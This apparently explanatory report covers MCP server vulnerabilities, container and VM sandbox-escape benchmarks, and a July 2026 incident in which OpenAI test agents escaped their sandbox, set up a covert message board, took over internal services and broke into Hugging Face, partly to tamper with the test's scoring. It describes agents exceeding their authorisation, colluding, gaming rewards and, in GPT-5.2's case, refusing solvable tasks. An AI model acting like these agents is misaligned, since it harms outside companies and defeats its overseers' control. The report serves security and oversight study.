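The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather tool as its example. Before a user asks an agent about the weather in New York, the agent's application requests a list of tools from the server. For the weather tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which defines the tool's inputs. The only input is a location, given as text.

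The model matches the question to the tool's description and produces a tool call with the location "New York". The client, the part of the application that handles MCP, sends the call to the server, which looks up the weather and returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client passes this text to the model, which writes the answer.

The specification puts checks at three points on this route. Before sending a call, the client should show the user its inputs, because a hijacked model could put private data in them. The server must then validate the inputs and control who may use the tool. The schema alone is a weak check, since it accepts any text as a location. Finally, the client should check the result before passing it to the model, because it could contain a prompt injection.

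Most of the client's duties are recommendations. The specification also says a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but that helps only if the person reads the request, and Claude Code's users often did not.

The server runs with its own permissions, regardless of any limits on the model. A remote server uses its operator's account, plus any access the user has granted it. A local server normally runs with the user's permissions. A local weather server, for example, only needs to contact a weather service, but unless someone restricts it, it can also read the user's files.

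### Two flaws in a folder check

Anthropic's Filesystem server lets an agent work with files in folders that the user has allowed. The server can usually open far more files than those, so the limit depends on a check in its code. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber of Cymulate, describes two ways to bypass this check. Beber was also one of the researchers who later found the settings flaws in Claude Code and Codex.

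One flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was a path traversal. The server checked whether a requested path began with the path of an allowed folder, so it also exposed files in neighbouring folders whose names began with the allowed folder's name.

CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links, as did one of the DuneSlide flaws found in Cursor the following year. A link inside an allowed folder could lead to a file outside it. Cymulate considered CVE-2025-53109 worse than CVE-2025-53110 because it removed the folder limit entirely and could lead to arbitrary code execution on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) give both flaws the same official score, 7.3 out of 10.

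Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* and *CVE-2025-53110* (both 2025). Users can also run the server in a container that holds only the allowed folders, so that a mistake in the check would expose little.

### Flaws in the programs that connect to servers

Some applications can use only local servers. The program mcp-remote connects them to remote ones, as SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* explains. During login, the remote server sends mcp-remote the web address of the login page. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) classes a flaw in mcp-remote as operating-system command injection, which means that text from the server could end up in a command run on the user's computer.

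A malicious server could take over the computer of anyone who connected to it through mcp-remote. The attack happened during login and required no tool call, so asking the user to approve each call would not have prevented it. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reported the flaw, which had a CVSS severity score of 9.6. Mitchell (2025) called it the first documented case of an untrusted MCP server gaining full code execution on a client's machine, in *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems*. Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote fixed the flaw.

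MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers during development, includes a proxy that can start local servers. The proxy did not check who was sending it requests (CVE-2025-49596, severity 9.4). According to Tenable, a developer's computer "could be fully compromised simply by visiting a malicious website". Lumelsky (2025) warned in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that attackers could then steal data, install backdoors and move on to other machines on the network.

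GitLab credits the discovery to Rémy Marot of Tenable. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, found the flaw independently, and Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* dates the two reports to 26 March and 18 April 2025. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. In September, GitLab's *CVE-2025-58444* (2025) described another flaw in the Inspector that allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside a trusted web page. A developer who connected the Inspector to a hostile server could again run the attacker's commands unintentionally. Version 0.16.6 fixed this by tightening the handling of web addresses.

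### Why the agent's sandbox does not confine its tools

A coding agent's sandbox typically covers only shell commands, and the application starts a local MCP server outside it.

Suppose the sandbox prevents commands from reading a folder of passwords, but the user has also installed an MCP file server with access to the whole disk. The model can request a file in that folder from the server, which opens it with its own permissions and returns the contents as text. No sandboxed command touched the file, so the sandbox worked as designed, but the model still has the passwords. Pillar's Docker escapes relied on the same gap, with Docker in place of the MCP server.

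The Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer privileges must restrict it themselves.

An earlier feature called Roots may have led some users to think that the protocol restricted which folders a server could access. In the November 2025 specification, Anthropic described Roots as a way for servers to ask which folders they should operate in, but a server that ignored the answer kept whatever access it had. The maintainers deprecated Roots in July 2026, though it will keep working for at least a year.

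The remedy is to confine the server as well. In *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, Trend Micro tested a containerized server for Playwright, a tool that controls web browsers, by requesting a system file. Trend Micro warned that without the container, anyone who could contact the server might have requested sensitive files from the host. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's own protections and filtering outgoing traffic through a proxy.

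A container cannot limit what a server does in someone's online accounts. The NSA's example is the server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Users gave it blanket permission to act for them in private and public projects. Researchers at Invariant Labs showed that private material could end up in a public project without the user's knowledge. Every step used access the user had granted, so the leak would not have required an escape from a container.

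In that case, protection has to come from narrower permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation advises limiting a server's access token, the key it presents to other services, to the permissions the server needs, and separating read access from write access. In one of GitHub's setups, the MCP server can only read, and a separate job with its own permission checks does the writing.

### How common the flaws are

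Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla confirmed 640, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. Nineteen of the reports were public when the study came out, and the rest were confidential to give the operators time to respond.

The study counts vulnerabilities rather than vulnerable servers, so 68 out of 414 is not the share of servers that are vulnerable. Some findings also rest on indirect evidence. Padilla inferred one request forgery from a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3.

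Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Some may use another kind of login, and the lack of OAuth is less alarming for a public weather service than for a company database. The 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls are more worrying, though the damage would depend on what each server's environment contained.

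Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one search were gone three days later, and took this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review. It could equally mean that many were short-lived experiments.

Large organisations make these mistakes too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found server-side request forgery flaws in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city, and that all five fixed them.

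A server can also become unsafe after a user approves it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description manipulated the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages, which the agent could access through a different, trusted server. The NSA warns that a server's abilities can often change without the user having to approve it again.

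*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) looked for such changes in a registry, a public directory of MCP servers. Half of the servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. It also found that 370 servers had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Many of these changes are probably innocent, since companies switch hosting providers and improve their products. But the registry keeps no history of tool definitions, so users cannot look up there how a tool was described when they approved it.

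### What the maintainers declined to change

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argued that the way applications start local servers is itself a vulnerability. The application runs a command it reads from its settings, so anyone who can influence those settings can run commands on the host. OX used this to run commands on six live platforms and counted ten resulting CVEs. One was in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to different models, and its developers patched it. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could cause a command to run without any click from the user (CVE-2026-30615). OX listed that flaw as reported but not as patched.

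OX asked Anthropic to fix the problem in MCP's official libraries by making them either run only permitted commands or start only servers listed in advance in a manifest. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers were responsible for checking their inputs. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives flexibility as the main reason, since a universal standard should not dictate which programs developers can run. In replies quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain also put the responsibility on application developers, and Cursor said that its users must accept any change to the settings. Anthropic did add a warning to its security policy that developers should use stdio with caution.

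Anthropic's argument is convincing when a user deliberately installs a local server, because the user has chosen to run a program and the protocol cannot make that program harmless. The argument is weaker when the command comes from a web form or a prompt injection. Leaving the check to each developer meant that many missed it, much as had happened with LangChain's calculators.

However, a list of permitted commands would have been only a partial fix. OX itself found a way around such a list (CVE-2026-30625) in Upsonic, a toolkit for building agents, and Codex's list of safe commands had failed too. A manifest would be stricter, as long as attackers could not edit it. OX's figure of 150 million downloads is also a poor measure of the danger, because an application is exposed only if untrusted text can reach its launch settings.

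### What the July 2026 version changed

The maintainers have been more willing to tighten the rules for remote servers. The version released on 28 July 2026 requires a client to check which login service sent a reply before acting on it. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) says this fixes a flaw that could make a client confuse two login services. The new version also forbids clients from reusing one login service's credentials with another.

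The same version removed sessions, in which a server remembered a client from one request to the next. Developers had asked for the change mainly to make servers more reliable and easier to run at scale, but it also moved some of the security work to them. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) cites a warning from the internet company Akamai that attackers may tamper with information the client now holds between requests. The specification therefore advises servers that use logins to check the caller's authorization on every call.

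SC Media also wrote that the new version makes OAuth 2.1 mandatory, but the published specification still includes advice for servers with no authentication, so a server can evidently still accept requests from anyone. New rules also don't protect servers that nobody updates, and Dhamsania (2026) warned in November, in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, that older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

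## Tests of whether models can break out of a sandbox

OpenAI's system card for o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024), a kind of safety report, described the model getting around a broken security test. The test's container had failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found a Docker service exposed by a configuration mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the container that revealed the answer. *Surprising misuse and alignment relevant excerpts* quotes OpenAI's statement that its infrastructure did not rely on that container for security. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reports no such behaviour in the finished o1.

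Since the o1-preview incident, in which nobody had asked the model to leave its container, researchers have built tests in which they tell models to try to escape, because anyone choosing a sandbox needs to know what a model could do if it tried.

### A container inside a virtual machine

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model is placed in a Linux container and told to escape. As in a capture-the-flag contest, it proves that it has succeeded by finding a piece of secret text, the flag. The flag is in a file on the host, which programs in the container should not be able to read.

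If the container ran directly on a real computer, a model that escaped would have free access to that computer. The researchers therefore run the container inside a virtual machine, which serves as its host and holds the flag. A model that escapes the container reaches the virtual machine but not the computer running the test. The weaknesses are all in the container's setup or the software around it, including the virtual machine's kernel, which the container shares. The barrier around the virtual machine has no known weakness.

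In each trial, the model writes shell commands, the test software runs them inside the container, and the model uses the results to choose what to try next. The model is told that it is in a container and has to escape, but not which weakness is present. It can use up to 2.5 million tokens, and only the exact text of the flag counts as success. Each model gets five trials on each of 18 tasks.

The 18 tasks cover three layers. Four involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the runtime, which starts containers and sets their permissions, and six involve the kernel. Ten tasks rely on flaws with CVE numbers, dating from 2016 to 2024. The other eight rely only on settings that give the container too much access, such as control of Docker.

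A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. Level 1 covers obvious configuration mistakes that take less than ten minutes to exploit, and level 5 covers flaws that take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently. Their ratings often differed from the first expert's by one level, but never by more than two.

### Results for the first nine models

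The larger models usually solved the tasks at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each had a success rate of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.56). Neither solved any tasks at levels 4 or 5.

Those two levels contain only five tasks, or 25 trials per model. No successes in 25 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, by the method Marchand and colleagues use for their confidence intervals. Many trials cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

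An attacker could also pay for longer attempts. Each tenfold increase in tokens raised the average success rate by roughly the same amount. Individual tasks did not always follow this pattern. In some, nearly all successful trials used a similar number of tokens, as if the model had to do a minimum amount of work to succeed.

GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 0.27 across all tasks, compared with 0.50 for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Stopping early may also explain the gap, since GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out in 92.3% of its failed trials. In some transcripts, it called a solvable task impossible or refused to continue without further authorisation. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model could not escape, because scores depend on willingness to keep trying as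 well as ability.

In separate trials, the researchers told the model which weakness to look for. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, this hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, which suggests that much of the early work was finding the weakness. With more tokens, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

During development, models also found four routes to the flag that the researchers had not planned. Two used the virtual machine's publicly known default login details, and two used a known kernel flaw other than the one the task was about. The researchers closed all four by replacing the login details and removing features and permissions that the tasks did not need. Even specialists in this kind of escape had left routes open without noticing, which is a good reason to distrust a sandbox that nobody has attacked.

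### Claude Mythos Preview and the longer runs

Marchand and colleagues soon updated the paper with results for newer models, which were given 100 million tokens per trial, forty times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once in five trials, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement in later models. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, had failed every trial at the two hardest levels.

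A model can solve every task at least once and still fail some trials. Marchand and colleagues report the number of failed trials for four of the newer models, and the success rates in this table are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Failed trials out of 90 | Success rate | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 84% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 30 | 67% | 19 |
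| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 66% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 64% | 15 |

In the crashes, the model broke its own sandbox while trying an exploit and could not continue. All of Mythos Preview's failures were crashes of this kind. The researchers count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would alert the operator and stop the agent. That makes sense when measuring escapes, but a crash can still do harm if the host is also running other people's programs. GPT-5.4-Pro's rate may be slightly too low because errors in OpenAI's service ended 11 of its trials.

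The newer models were more capable and had larger token budgets. The older models never had the larger budget, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from each. The budget probably mattered, since *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites another study from the UK AI Security Institute in which models got steadily further through an attack on a corporate network as their token budgets grew. The best run completed 22 of 32 steps with 100 million tokens. On SandboxEscapeBench's harder tasks, the gains levelled off, but the researchers attribute this largely to the crashes.

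### What the benchmark leaves out

Every task in SandboxEscapeBench contains a known weakness that the researchers added on purpose. A high score means that a model can find and exploit an existing weakness. It does not measure how likely a well-maintained container is to have one. An operator could remove all 18 weaknesses by correcting settings and installing updates. Nobody was watching for an attack during the trials, so the model had no need to hide, and in most tasks it started with root access inside the container.

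The benchmark also excludes escapes through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, so its results apply to containers and not to the virtual machines or microVMs that large providers tend to use. Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on Docker alone, citing guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that treats a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it for further protection.

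In other respects, the test may understate the danger. The agents were simple, without web search or memory between trials, and the tasks contained no zero-days, which the strongest models can now find on their own.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, groups SandboxEscapeBench with five other papers, two of which test rather different things. RedCode tests whether agents will write or run code known to be risky. Across more than 4,000 cases and 19 models, agents rejected risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs. SandboxEval tests the environment itself, checking whether model-written code can leak data, change files or reach the network.

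### Three rounds against a virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports an experiment with the kind of escape that SandboxEscapeBench leaves out. Dinaburg works at the security company Trail of Bits, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The idea for the experiment came from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment while working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

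The target was a virtual machine of the kind Dinaburg normally used as a sandbox. It ran under QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, on a Linux computer used for software development. Dinaburg told the agent that it was in a capture-the-flag contest and had to break out of the virtual machine and read a flag.

The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine to work, because Dinaburg expected escape attempts to crash the virtual machine, which would also have stopped an agent running inside it. This made cheating possible, since the agent was already on the host that it was supposed to reach by escaping. Dinaburg accepted this because the computer held nothing important and a person could check the finished exploit for cheating. Running on the host may also have made the task easier, since an agent there can see which software the host is running.

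In the first round, the agent found that the host's kernel had a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. No exploit for it was public, so the agent wrote one, which crashed the host about an hour after the start. This was not strictly an escape, but Dinaburg counts it as the first of three, reasoning that a little more work would have made the exploit succeed.

Dinaburg then installed the latest kernel available for Debian 12, an older release that still receives security updates. In the second round, the agent escaped to the host through published flaws that were not yet fixed in Debian 12. The developers had fixed one of them without labelling it a security problem, so it had no CVE number to prompt anyone to install the fix.

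For the third round, Dinaburg built QEMU from its newest source code with only the features the virtual machine needed. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours, gave up on several approaches, and then escaped using three zero-days. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer after crashes.

Fully up-to-date software would probably have prevented the first two results but not the third. Dinaburg concluded that "you can no longer assume a mere VM will contain" a sufficiently advanced agent, and that operators should treat such an agent like a patient, well-resourced intruder.

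Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agreed, but some commenters on the post objected to the experiment. One doubted that the agent would have had much success without internet access, which it had used to fetch code and research papers. That objection is fair for anyone who can disconnect their agent, but Dinaburg wanted to contain an agent that has to download and build software and therefore needs at least some access.

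Another reader passed on a reply from Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer. Bonzini said one of the flaws was in a feature "only needed for Windows XP/2003" that ought to be retired, and linked to a patch. Dinaburg's reduced version of QEMU still included this feature, which almost nobody needs.

### Tests in which the sandbox held

Dinaburg also tried the agent against Firecracker, the software that runs Vercel's microVMs. Its developers built it for security and gave it few features to attack. The agent crashed the machine through kernel flaws that newer versions of Linux had already fixed, but it did not escape. Dinaburg called Firecracker a substantially harder target but said the agent might have succeeded with more time.

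A single extra barrier also stopped one of the agent's attempts in the QEMU experiment. The agent had found a program on the host with a known flaw that Debian 12 had not fixed. It could not finish the attack because the program was restricted by AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program may do.

Vercel's contest in August 2026 tested Firecracker much harder. Guillermo Rauch, the company's chief executive, said in The Stack's *vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox* that the contest would bring transparency to "what frontier models can and cannot do". It led Paulos Yibelo to PwnEscape, a kernel flaw that Rauch confirmed on 3 October, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* later described how code in a Firecracker microVM could use the flaw to run as root on the host.

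This is consistent with Dinaburg's result, because Yibelo's team directed the work and used a model to help. But it makes a model's failure to escape over some hours less reassuring. The kernel under Firecracker contained a serious flaw all along, and GPT-5.6-Cyber had not found a way to escape through it.

Tests of hardened containers are fewer and weaker. Intelligibberish's *Claude vs Hardened Container* describes a small test in which Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus 4.5 examined a container with restricted system calls, limited access to memory and no way to load new code into the kernel. Neither escaped, and Opus 4.5 concluded that an escape would need an unpatched flaw in the kernel or the runtime. That agrees with SandboxEscapeBench, whose tasks all depend on either an excessive permission or a known flaw. However, a model's conclusion that escape is impossible is weak evidence,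 since GPT-5.2 concluded the same about tasks that had a solution.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) reports a larger test in which nine models attacked a sandbox that combined a container without normal network access, limits on files and a filter on system calls. Some found a gap in the filter and used it to reach the internet. The Linux kernel's documentation had included a warning about this mistake for a decade. Newer models tried more of the standard attacks but did not find the gap.

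CoSAI thinks safety training may have made the newer models less likely to discover such exploits. If so, the sandbox held only because of how those models behaved, and a model without that training could still escape. The fix is to correct the filter. CoSAI also recommends automatically checking before each run that the sandbox blocks what it should, which could have caught this gap before any model did.

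A container can fail while a stronger barrier behind it holds. In a test that Anthropic described in April 2026, a simulated user asked Mythos Preview to escape its container and send a message. According to CoSAI, the model developed an exploit, gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services, and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of the exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic said this was not a full escape from containment. The sandbox was on a separate computer from the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Mythos Preview did not reach them or any of the company's internal systems.

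*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that Anthropic and OpenAI both recorded escape attempts by coding agents during internal tests in mid-2026, and that none succeeded "against properly hardened environments". The agents had collected passwords and keys from their environments and tried to install programs that would keep listening for network connections. The book gives no success rates and does not describe the environments, so it is unclear whether "properly hardened" refers to particular settings or simply to the sandboxes that the agents failed to escape.

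## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to do well on the test, and nobody had asked them to attack another company.

The incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol. The article summarises a study in which two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

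### The test and its sandbox

The test the models were taking, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), contains 898 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs JavaScript. An agent receives the program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn the bug into a working attack and use it to read a secret flag.

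To succeed at a task, an agent must capture the flag using the intended vulnerability and not some easier route. A second model reads the agent's transcript to check this. With a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

OpenAI ran its own copy of the test. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, and used versions of the models that refused fewer of those requests. Some agents could also reason for far longer than any customer's agent can.

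Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so the containers could contact Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted on its internal network. If Artifactory doesn't have a package, it downloads the package from a public registry, keeps a copy and passes it on.

This left the same kind of gap that AIR later found in Vercel's sandbox. An agent could reach the internet if it could make Artifactory fetch something other than a package.

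Many of OpenAI's containers also logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let them write files as well as read them. Agents that were supposed to work alone could therefore leave files there for each other.

### Messages, an alert and an outage

The agents started using Artifactory as a shared space during training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a protein database file, deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The agents were now exchanging messages through Artifactory, using only the credential OpenAI had given them.

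By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a server-side request forgery flaw in Artifactory, partly using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used another flaw, in how Artifactory renewed logins, to make themselves administrators of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, and decided the run did not have to stop.

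It went on for another week, until the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. Responders then found an administrator account that the agents had created and add-ons that let them run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and reported the login flaw to JFrog. OpenAI says the leaders handling this incident did not understand the significance of the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

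OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Later that day they found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory, and more than fifty agents posted within a few hours.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, so the incident was an escape to the host as well as to the network. One agent then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent used a zero-day to go through Artifactory instead.

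Another agent took over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The agents used the application as a base outside OpenAI. They controlled the customer's container, but Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

Several agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about ExploitGym. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face's servers process them. One flaw exposed files on the server, including credentials. The other was a template injection, a close relative of eval injection in which the server runs text from an uploaded settings file as code.

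Agents then collected more credentials and moved from server to server. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one container to having administrator or host-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

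Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring that uses language models to sort real signals from noise. Its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. They instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

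OpenAI found out through a separate attack on its own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and used a published Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) to get from a container to its host. The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. One agent also solved a task in the intended way three minutes before the shutdown began.

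On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intruder, and this overlap connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had root access to at least one. They copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also proposed a change to its private source code, but nobody merged it.

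The agents did much less damage to customers than this access would have allowed. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, they opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The only other customer records they read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or published packages.

OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that the incident also affected four accounts on four other services. Agents had found the passwords or keys in public places. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, but the company had to rebuild a research cluster and delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

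Hugging Face fixed both flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's patched version of Artifactory listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Another flaw, CVE-2026-66384, had let an agent put its own container image into Artifactory's store under a trusted name. OpenAI found no sign that any other run used the image.

The legal position is less clear. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". Schneier asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet.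 Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

### What the agents were after

At first, both companies explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to ExploitGym. But the transcripts show that agents worked out a general way to produce the flags within four hours of setting up the July message board, so most of them soon had the answer to their task.

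But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper online and learned that a second model checks how an agent got its flag. They expected to fail that check. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick or tamper with it. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack.

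OpenAI's copy of the test did not include the check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

Some agents recognised that the intrusion went too far. OpenAI's August account quotes one that read about it on the board and called it "clearly unethical. We won't." Another hesitated before running code on Hugging Face's servers because its task did not cover outside companies. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this message, in effect a prompt injection written by another agent, as authorisation and went ahead.

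### The causes OpenAI names

The agents got their first message board through the shared credential, and they later used that credential to become administrators of Artifactory. Removing the credential in July helped only briefly, because by then the agents were looking for other ways to use the service.

Artifactory was a greater weakness because OpenAI relied on it to keep the containers off the internet, and it was also the only thing that containers in different runs shared. When agents took control of it, they defeated both the network restriction and the separation between agents. The outbound controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly on 9 July, but they let Artifactory's own traffic through. OpenAI concluded that its controls must be independent, so that the failure of one does not disable another.

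Training also contributed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI found cases in which it had rewarded break-ins. One agent had to rewrite a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received the reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent found that its browser had root access and used it to change the time.

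OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also increased. OpenAI believes this communication developed from training that deliberately taught models to share work with other agents.

These trends fit the explanation but cannot show that the rewards caused the break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that provides more direct evidence. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face case, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved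 nearly as badly. Another language model simulated the computer systems, so the result is better evidence of what the trained model would attempt than of whether it would succeed.

The remaining cause was the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they had to reason. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

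### Bad configuration or bad conduct

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Much evidence supports this. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May, identified the message board in June and found a full takeover of Artifactory on 5 July, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June and kept it stopped until someone understood the board, the Hugging Face breach would probably not have happened.

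A badly guarded exit does not explain why the models looked for one. They found new exits after OpenAI had closed the ones it knew about, and some of these were zero-days, which reviewing the settings would not have revealed. Willison (2026) suspected in August that the most important fact about the incident was that the behaviour first appeared while OpenAI was training a new model. OpenAI's later findings about rewarded shortcuts support that suspicion.

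The models' conduct seems to be what was new. Shared passwords, over-trusted services and ignored alerts have helped human intruders for decades. In earlier cases of indirect prompt injection, a hostile person had to supply the goal, but here it came from an ordinary test. OpenAI's lapses determined how long the agents had and how far they got. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but the same model would still have tended to look for ways around its limits, including in jobs that require internet access.

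After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Even a low rate could matter in a large test, however, because hundreds of agents copied what a few had discovered.

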